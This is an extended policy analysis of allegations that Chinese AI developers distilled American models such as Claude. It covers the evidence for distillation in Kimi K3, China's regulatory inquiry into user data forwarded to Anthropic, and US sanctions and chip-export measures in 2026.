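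This is good evidence that Moonshot's engineers did original work, but it doesn't show what they trained K3 on, because a company can train a new architecture on another model's answers. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data either. Moonshot also credits part of the 2.5-fold gain to its data rather than to the design, and does not say how large that part is.

科技日报 also argued that K3 was too good to have been made by distillation, just as nobody gets top marks by copying homework. For support, it quoted Lambert's view that Chinese companies are as good at building models as the leading American ones. But Lambert also believes that Chinese companies distil American models, though he disagrees with Washington about how much they gain from it.

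### Signs of Claude in K3's behaviour

K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, about one time in ten according to a user whom Mowshowitz quotes. The same user compared K3's answers with those of many other models, using a statistical measure of how predictable one model's text is from another's, and found the resemblance to Claude "very suspicious". Others noticed that K3's chain of thought follows Claude's pattern, for instance by ending with decisions about formatting.

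Lambert attributes K3's habit of identifying itself as Claude to fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the next token of its examples and so picks up phrases that occur often in them. He thinks K3 probably picked up the habit from Claude's reasoning, not its ordinary answers. If so, the habit is evidence that Moonshot trained on chains of thought, which Anthropic and OpenAI say the company went to great lengths to extract.

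Research supports the idea that text can be traced to the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified, about 97 per cent of the time, which of five models, including Claude and DeepSeek, had written a text. The classifier still worked well after another model had paraphrased or translated the text. They also found that two models became much harder to tell apart once both had been fine-tuned on the same answers from ChatGPT.

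These methods are better at detecting that a model resembles Claude than at explaining why, since the model could have learned from Claude's writing on the web or in public training sets. In *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested how often models contradicted themselves about their identity and how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's. They found strong signs of distillation in most of the well-known models they tested, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Such signs are therefore common, and they can't show whether anyone broke a contract.

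K3's rate of one in ten, if accurate, seems too high to come from stray web pages alone. Together with the similarities in K3's reasoning, this rate makes it likely that Moonshot trained on some quantity of Claude's text. But the evidence comes mostly from informal tests that users ran in the days after the launch, and these tests do not distinguish Fable's text from Opus's.

K3's weaknesses are more ambiguous evidence. One tester found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests, and another suggested that Chinese companies struggle to distil security skills because American models refuse security-related requests. Mowshowitz found this interesting because Fable blocks most hacking tasks. But a developer that left hacking out of its training data would get the same weakness.

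### The release dates on DeepSeek's list

Public release dates show an error in the agencies' account of DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| American model on the list | Public release | First V3 or R1 version released afterwards |
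|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | original V3, or R1-0528 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
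| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

Nine of the twelve American models on the list came out too late to help train the original R1. The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families, because DeepSeek kept using those names for updated models. If so, each of the twelve came out early enough to have helped train at least one version.

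But the later versions do not fix the agencies' dates. DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic released it at the end of September. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are also doubtful, because they came out in August, which is late for "mid-2025". Most likely, the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or they combined lists from different periods. The mistake is careless in a document whose readers have to take the evidence on trust, but it doesn't show that the campaign never happened.

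The mistake matters more for the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to contribute to V3's training. Most of the agencies' list therefore doesn't support the complaint.

They set out the list without commenting on the discrepancy. China's Commerce Ministry did not mention these dates in its September reply, although in July it had made an argument based on release dates, and these would have supported its case better than most of the points it made.

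### What 151 million exchanges amount to

If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, they would come to about 302 billion tokens, or 0.3 trillion. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the whole haul would be about 0.8 per cent of that. (Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers for later Qwen models, which makes Qwen3 only a yardstick.)

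The result depends heavily on the assumed length. Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns implied between about 9,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total for 151 million exchanges | Compared with Qwen3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 0.8% |
| 9,000 | 1.4 trillion | 3.8% |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 10.5% |

The higher figures probably overstate the amount of useful material. A programming agent resends the earlier conversation with every request, so a count that includes requests as well as answers counts much of the text repeatedly. Even the highest figure is only about a tenth of Qwen3's pretraining data, so most of the knowledge in a model like Qwen must come from somewhere else.

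Fine-tuning sets are far smaller. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times as many, so it could have discarded 99 per cent of them and still had more examples than DeepSeek used. In tokens, even the lowest estimate for the exchanges is 47 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for R1's fine-tuning.

But a complete example can span many exchanges, since an agent may need a hundred requests to finish one programming task. If Alibaba had collected only tasks of that length, it would have about 1.5 million examples, roughly twice R1's set. That would still be plenty for fine-tuning, which is probably the best use of such data.

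Both comparisons are needed because pretraining and fine-tuning do different things. A model acquires most of its knowledge and basic abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches it to apply them to long problems. The Gemini experiment shows how much a thousand good examples can do for a model that already knows the mathematics. A critic who cites only the pretraining comparison will therefore underestimate distillation, but the fine-tuning comparison on its own leaves out how much the student had to know beforehand.

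### How much distillation can transfer

DeepSeek published some of the best evidence that distillation works. In its R1 paper, the company fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions, and the model scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. The same Qwen model scored only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Distillation can evidently bring a small model close to a larger one in mathematics, at a much lower cost than reinforcement learning.

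It's harder to say what a very large model gains from distillation. K3 had a strong foundation of its own, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important for this reason. He expects it to help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics, and needs some good examples to start with. OpenAI's November experiment fits this view, since a student that had seen only summaries recovered much of the lost performance through reinforcement learning.

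The strongest model is not always the best teacher. OpenThoughts, a research project on training data for reasoning models, found in 2025 that Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced better student models than DeepSeek's much larger R1, although R1 scored higher on most tests. Lambert points out that researchers have often struggled to switch to stronger teachers. This is another reason to doubt that a few weeks of access to Fable transformed K3.

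Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model that favored owls could pass on this preference through lists of numbers. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or a closely matched model. K3 and Claude presumably did not, so K3 would have had to learn Claude's traits from the content of what Claude wrote.

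Most independent assessments of K3 attribute well under half of its results to distillation. The forecaster Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, attributed 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude, with more than half of that coming from the use of American models to judge or select Moonshot's own data. He attributed a larger share, 25 per cent, to training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. These figures are guesses about the unusual part of K3's scores, not its overall ability.

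Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so his opinion deserves some weight. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American leaders. Mowshowitz thought its later training was less far behind, partly because of distillation, and attributed many of K3's gains to its large size.

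Mowshowitz also cited a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which put K3 exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. That counts against the idea that Fable produced a sudden jump. It can't rule out a steady contribution from distillation, because the earlier Chinese models may have benefited from it too.

None of this supports the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. The best evidence concerns one company's model and suggests that distillation made a useful but limited contribution. The other companies may differ. Lambert dismissed the use of Claude in reinforcement learning as involving "very small numbers of samples", which fits what Anthropic disclosed in February. Anthropic's September figures for DeepSeek and Z.AI were much larger, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of those companies'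 models.

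## China's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data

The Chinese government publicly rejected the American accusations of distillation, but it reportedly took one of Anthropic's charges seriously. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot as of 22 September 2026. Anthropic had alleged twelve days earlier that the two companies forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and the regulator wanted to know whether sensitive Chinese data had reached an American company that way.

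### What the regulator reportedly did

The Cyberspace Administration sent officials to both companies' offices, where they questioned executives and other staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The government feared that the companies had exposed military, police and corporate data to the United States and broken China's data-security rules. These kinds of data match the examples in Anthropic's report.

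The Information attributed its story to unnamed "people with knowledge of the matter". News sites in several languages repeated the report within a day without confirming it. In *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Stan (2026) wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified the report and that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

Some coverage also made the suspected leak look larger than it was. The Israeli news site ynet reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly exchanged more than 35 million messages with Claude. That is roughly the total for both companies' alleged distillation campaigns, and the forwarded requests were only part of it.

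Anthropic's report, not the US agencies' advisory of two days earlier, prompted the inquiry. Jing Yang, one of the two reporters on the story, wrote on X that the regulator had summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report. That list differs from the advisory's list of six.

### Why Alibaba was not the focus

Alibaba allegedly accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's report. But Yang wrote that the inquiry "quickly zeroed in on DeepSeek and Moonshot due to the examples the report detailed".

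That makes sense if the regulator cared more about what the requests contained than how many there were. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding Qwen customers' requests. Prompts written for training may contain nothing confidential, even if there are millions of them, but a single forwarded conversation can contain a working password. Alibaba's engineers may have revealed some of the company's own code to Anthropic, but that is mainly a commercial problem for Alibaba.

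Anthropic accused only DeepSeek and Moonshot of relaying customers' requests through Claude. Stan described all seven companies as doing this, which would make the regulator's choice of those two hard to understand. Xiaomi allegedly did something similar, saving its customers' conversations and running them through Claude later, and Caixin grouped it with DeepSeek and Moonshot when it reported the user-data charge on 12 September. The regulator may have been less worried about Xiaomi because its alleged campaign was comparatively small and because Anthropic suspected the company was after foreign developers' requests, which would contain fewer Chinese secrets.

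### Chinese law on sending data abroad

Training a model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms of service, which Chinese regulators have no duty to enforce. But Chinese law restricts sending Chinese users' information to Claude for any purpose, and those restrictions would apply even if Anthropic had approved the requests.

The main statutes are the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law, both in force since 2021. Personal information means anything that relates to an identifiable person. Sensitive personal information includes biometric, medical and financial details and records of a person's movements. "Important data" is a separate category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

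A company must normally complete one of several procedures before it sends such data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration relaxed the thresholds in March 2024. For companies that do not run critical infrastructure, they are:

| Data sent abroad since 1 January of the current year | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Any important data | pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration |
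| Personal information of at least 1 million people, or sensitive information of at least 10,000 | pass the same assessment |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | sign and file a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtain certification |
| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | none of these procedures |

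Even below the lowest threshold, the company has to tell people where their information is going and why, and it generally needs their separate consent. A Kimi customer who thought Kimi was answering could not have consented to a transfer to Anthropic.

The number of people affected is unknown, since one customer can send hundreds of requests and many requests contain no personal information. But sensitive information about even one person requires a contract or certification, unless an exemption applies. The camera footage from Chengdu that one Kimi user loaded would very probably count as sensitive information.

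Moonshot and DeepSeek probably could not have completed these procedures. The foreign recipient must sign the standard contract, and an application for a security assessment must include the agreement between the two sides. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies and is unlikely to have signed either document. If Anthropic's account is accurate and the requests contained sensitive personal information, the transfers could hardly have been lawful.

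The companies would have some defences. The 2024 rules exempt transfers needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a foreign hotel booking. Moonshot could argue that it needed Claude to answer its customers, although it had its own model for that. Under the same rules, companies need not treat data as "important" for the security assessment unless the authorities have told them it is or have published that classification. DeepSeek could say that nobody had classified the material its customers pasted into a coding tool as important.

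Customers may also be partly to blame. A soldier or police contractor who enters secret material into a commercial chatbot may have broken secrecy rules before the operator forwards anything.

Chinese regulations have required providers of generative AI to protect personal information since August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulations also forbid providers to pass users' inputs and usage records to others unlawfully, whether in China or abroad, so a company could break them even by forwarding conversations to another firm in Beijing.

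For serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time. Illegally exporting important data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan and the loss of a business licence. As Stan pointed out, the Cyberspace Administration also licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order products withdrawn. A withdrawal could hurt a young company that depends on one chatbot more than a fine would.

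The regulator has punished a large technology company severely before. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws, and fined two of its executives 1 million yuan each.

### The summer action against transfer stations

Chinese authorities had worried about data reaching American models for months before Anthropic's report. On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned developers about transfer stations. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) lists privacy breaches and illicit data trading among the ministry's concerns. Anthropic described the same trade in its September report.

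Two weeks after the warning, the state-run China News Service ran a headline saying that the stations faced a clean-up "storm". By early August, several of them had stopped or reduced their connections to GPT, Claude and other foreign models, according to *中共封杀海外AI中转站* (The Epoch Times, 2026). In screenshots of a group chat, one operator said that police in Hangzhou had summoned and disciplined him, and had given him a deadline to remove platforms that lacked the necessary business qualifications.

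The evidence for police involvement is weak. The Epoch Times, which is strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, based its account of the summons on screenshots circulating online. However, the closures are consistent with the ministry's warning, and the police demand, as the operator described it, concerned business licences, not distillation.

The authorities took these steps at least a month before the US advisory, so the advisory cannot have caused them. The steps did serve one of the agencies' aims, because American companies also want the transfer stations closed. Beijing said publicly that it was worried about what Chinese users send out through the stations, whereas Washington is concerned with what Chinese developers obtain through them.

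On 23 September, *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported that many relay servers were still helping people in China hide their identity from American AI providers. The article's summary gives a much lower figure, "over 10,800", but even that would be a large market seven weeks after the closures.

Closing transfer stations would not necessarily stop the practice that Anthropic described. People who buy Claude access from a transfer station know their requests go to a foreign model and can heed a warning about the risk. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, however, had chosen Chinese services, perhaps partly to keep their data in China.

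### Audits and bans at other companies

Other Chinese AI companies were starting their own audits, according to *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026).

The Huxiu essay on the founders suggested what such audits might find. In its account, engineers had checked whether their accounts worked, whether the relay was stable and whether Anthropic would ban them, but not what customers were uploading. The engineers wanted a small number of good reasoning examples, but because nothing filtered the requests first, they also sent documents, code, surveillance images and live passwords abroad. The essay's account is a reconstruction from Anthropic's allegations, but it is a believable explanation of how a company could leak secrets without meaning to.

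The author doubted that a written prohibition would stop engineers with performance targets to meet, and recommended building systems that cannot make the connection. The author also predicted that government and corporate customers would start to demand proof of where their data goes, which would give companies a commercial reason for audits whatever the regulator decided.

ByteDance, which Anthropic has not accused of distillation, had begun checking its training data more than three years earlier. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models* summarises an article by the Chinese technology journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous sources familiar with the company's discussions. In 2023, some ByteDance engineers used answers from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April the company introduced checks on the use of GPT's API, and its model team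 then banned GPT's answers from its training data. ByteDance later tested samples of its own models' output for similarity to GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labellers had secretly used GPT.

Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI laboratory, tried to change the policy at least three times, according to Luo:

- After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some proposed adding answers from leading American models to Seed's training data. ByteDance refused.
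- Around the end of 2025, American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips, and their view gained ground in the laboratory, but senior managers still withheld approval.
- After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, researchers offered a compromise. Seed would distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without fake accounts. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected this too.

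Seed then explicitly banned distillation of open-weight models, including K3, and introduced technical checks to trace suspected cases. It may still distil ByteDance's own models. TechNode (2026) cautioned that the reported policy was not a companywide ban on every form of distillation. The Huxiu essay wrongly dated Zhang's speech to the Seed team to 6 August; TechNode reported that day that he had spoken in July.

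ByteDance's motives are disputed. People close to the company told The Information that its troubles with the US government over TikTok were one reason for the ban, but Luo's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) noted that the policy reportedly began before avoiding American retaliation could have been a commercial priority. Fear of retaliation is therefore a less likely motive for the original rule than for its extension in the summer of 2026, when Washington was already threatening sanctions over K3.

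ByteDance's ban controls what goes into the company's models, while the regulator's inquiry concerned data leaving China. A company that does not distil Claude has less reason to send it customers' conversations, but its programmers could still paste confidential code into an American model to fix a bug.

### The inquiry up to December

When Stan wrote on 22 September 2026, the inquiry was open and the Cyberspace Administration had not decided on a penalty. As far as is publicly known, by early December it had announced no findings or penalties against DeepSeek or Moonshot, and no new rules in response to the case.

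Eleven weeks is not long for such a case, since the regulator took more than a year to fine Didi. But it announced the Didi inquiry in July 2021 and ordered the company's app out of Chinese app stores within days. It is not known to have taken any comparable public step against Kimi or DeepSeek.

The regulator publicises punishments when it wants to deter others. In the campaign against AI misuse that Xinhua described on 2 September, it had acted against more than 49,000 accounts and published examples. Openly punishing Moonshot or DeepSeek for sending customers' data to Claude would be more awkward, because it would confirm that the company had been using Claude. The Commerce Ministry had already said that the American charges had no factual basis. A private order to stop would protect the data without that embarrassment, and outsiders might never learn of it.

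## Sanctions, export controls and talks with Beijing

As far as is publicly known, the US executive branch penalised nobody for distillation between 8 September and early December 2026, whether through Treasury sanctions, Entity List additions, visa limits, criminal charges or procurement bans.

In November the Commerce Department restricted the renting of American chips abroad and blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, one of them reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Both steps affected Chinese AI companies, and the department's stated reasons for both concerned chips.

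### The shelved blacklisting

In 2025, well before the advisory, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off on listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters revealed the delay on 17 June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the committee's approval normally leads to a listing.

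The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, the committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. On paper, a single department can keep a company on the list even if the others want it removed. That makes a listing hard to trade away in later negotiations, which may be another reason to hesitate before adding a company.

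In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The known case against the company was based on that allegation, not on distillation. If the administration revived the listing, it could rely on the same allegation and would not have to prove that DeepSeek had distilled Claude or GPT.

Two of the companies accused of distillation were already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Z.AI in January 2025, saying the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. It had added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation, but the three agencies did not.

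In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its separate list of "Chinese military companies". *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that the same update added Baidu and the carmaker BYD and raised the total from 134 to 188 entities. The update also restored the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which the Pentagon had briefly removed in February.

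Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been barred from signing contracts with companies on this list, but other Americans may still trade with them. Lawyers told Liu that the main dangers were to the companies' reputations and, later, to their access to American investment. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by 1.43 per cent the day after the listing. Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba of distillation is dated two days after the listing, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

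### The threats of July

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July led American officials to threaten penalties for distillation itself. By 21 July, Bessent was threatening sanctions against Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called the alleged distillation "IP theft". Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, a few days before publishing his open letter in defence of distillation.

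On 27 July, the same day as its warning, the Chinese Commerce Ministry also protested against a new American tariff of 12.5 per cent on Chinese goods, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek would have added to a wider trade dispute in which both governments had other interests at stake.

On the day of the advisory, Bessent repeated his seven-week-old threat of sanctions. He could now point to a public accusation by three agencies, but he set no deadline and named no company that would be sanctioned.

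### What the penalties could stop

None of the available penalties would physically stop a Chinese developer from sending requests to an American model. The table shows what each penalty restricts and how far the US government had used it against the accused companies.

| Tool | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American goods, software and technology going to the company | Z.AI and SenseTime listed earlier on other grounds; DeepSeek's listing shelved; a reported Alibaba subsidiary listed in November over chips |
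| Treasury sanctions | assets in the United States and dealings with Americans | threatened in July and September; none known over distillation |
| Pentagon list | contracts with the Defense Department | Alibaba listed in June |
| Visa limits | travel to the United States by executives and engineers | none known over distillation |
| Criminal charges | people and companies that prosecutors can bring to court | none known over distillation |
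| Bans on official use | use of a company's products by government staff | several governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025 over data security |

The Entity List does little to stop distillation. If the agencies are right, Z.AI was still distilling American models more than a year after it was listed. The list restricts what American suppliers send to a company, but a distiller needs only a model's answers to its prompts. Americans can also still buy from a listed company or download its open-weight models.

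A Commerce Department listing would still make it harder for DeepSeek to buy hardware and software. American rules already kept the most advanced chips out of China, but a listed company also needs a licence for ordinary servers, software and components. DeepSeek would also find it harder to get the less advanced AI chips that Washington has sometimes allowed Chinese customers to buy. This would slow its work in general, whether or not it distilled anything.

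Treasury sanctions would hurt far more. They usually freeze a company's US assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, and foreign banks tend to avoid it too. Moonshot could lose American customers and many foreign investors. Alibaba is a harder target because its shares trade in New York, so sanctions would also hurt American shareholders. The Treasury also could not recall the copies of K3 that people worldwide have already downloaded.

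Sanctions could also create legal risk for the American AI companies. Sanctioned developers would have no reason to stop using resellers and false accounts. Under American sanctions law, a company can face a civil penalty for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it didn't know who the customer was. Anthropic and OpenAI could then be penalized for each fraudulent account they failed to catch, unless the Treasury exempted them.

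The penalties would therefore have to work by deterrence. Developers would need to expect that Washington would trace the requests to them and that the punishment would outweigh the value of the training data. They also become less likely to believe such threats each time one is not carried out.

The threats may still have had some effect, perhaps contributing to ByteDance's wider ban on distillation that summer. Anthropic's figures don't show whether they did, because the campaigns it described in September had mostly taken place before Bessent first spoke.

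### The November rule on rented chips

In mid-November the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls. A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive advanced American chips anywhere outside the United States, including at a subsidiary abroad (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips, install them in its own data centre and rent the computing power to a customer in Beijing, who could use it to train a model over the internet.

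Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

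An Nvidia H100, a common chip for AI training, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same score but slower links between chips. That cluster would score almost three times the threshold. By contrast, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 of Gemini's solutions using 16 H100s, about 2 per cent of the threshold.

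The rule is therefore much better suited to stopping the pretraining of a large model than a small round of fine-tuning on another model's answers. It could still hinder a distiller, because fine-tuning a model as large as K3 takes far more than 16 chips, as does the reinforcement learning that usually follows. It would also hinder a Chinese developer that had never sent a request to Claude.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among data centres that are linked and run as one system. The rule also applies if a data centre first serves other customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies' operations there are exempt.

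The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. By early December the rule had not forced any of them to cut off an existing customer.

The government's stated reason for the rule was access to chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's text as saying that it will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The announcement does not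 mention distillation.

Criticism of the Commerce Department explains the rule's timing better than the advisory does. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the measure as overdue and suggested that issuing it could help the department answer its critics. Much of the criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, though he soon returned. Bessent had publicly complained that the department was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

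The announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent was therefore involved in both the rule and the threats over distillation. He may have seen both as parts of one policy towards Chinese AI, but the announcement doesn't connect them.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The repeal also removed an export control on the weights of certain AI models. This does not affect distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights.

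It is uncertain whether tighter chip controls will reduce distillation. A company with less computing power can do less with the answers it collects. But scarce chips also make ready-made training data more valuable, as supporters of distillation at ByteDance had argued. Controls that slow Chinese developers down could therefore lead them to send more requests to Claude.

### Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary

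After the rule, the Commerce Department added companies to the Entity List. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported Megaspeed's listing on 23 November, the day the department filed it for publication. The filing also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, most of them connected with Megaspeed. Each now needs a licence for anything subject to American export rules, which the department will normally refuse.

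The Commerce Department listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the official text, noted that the text does not claim anyone had proved a diversion. The department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges.

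One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters, though the official text does not name its parent company. Alibaba called the decision to list Apex "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use "all legal avenues" against it, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

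This is the closest Washington came to penalising one of the six named companies after the advisory, but the stated grounds do not suggest that it was a punishment for distillation. The charge against Apex concerns where hardware might go, and Alibaba's denial addresses only that charge.

The listing also does not cover Alibaba itself. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it until 9 November 2026. Even if the rule were in force, it would cover a subsidiary of Apex but not the company that owns Apex.

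The chip rule may affect Alibaba more. According to ChinaTechNews, the company forecast in the week before the listing that its AI revenue growth would slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, and said it was relying on chips it designed itself to soften the long-term effect of US limits on remote access.

The usual explanation for Washington's restraint is concern for relations with Beijing, but that concern evidently did not rule out the November measures. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument. That matches Reuters' account of why the DeepSeek listing stalled. Yet the administration announced the chip rule just before Trump met Xi and filed the new listings four days after the meeting.

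The targets may explain the difference. The November measures fell mainly on data centres and intermediaries in third countries, and Washington could present them as enforcement of existing controls. Sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot would single out well-known Chinese companies for conduct that Beijing defends as normal. The Megaspeed affair had also put domestic pressure on the administration to act on chips, and nothing comparable happened over distillation that autumn.

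### Trump's meetings with Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The earlier meetings had produced a framework for reducing tariffs and extended the two countries' trade truce to 10 January 2027. Chinese countermeasures against new sanctions could have put both at risk.

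The Washington summit took place just over two weeks after the advisory. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs. The channel made the dialogue on AI that China's Commerce Ministry had mentioned in its reply to the advisory somewhat more concrete.

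An incident channel is poorly suited to a complaint about distillation. Each government has an interest in hearing quickly if the other's AI system behaves dangerously, because neither wants an accident to lead to a military crisis, but their interests conflict over distillation.

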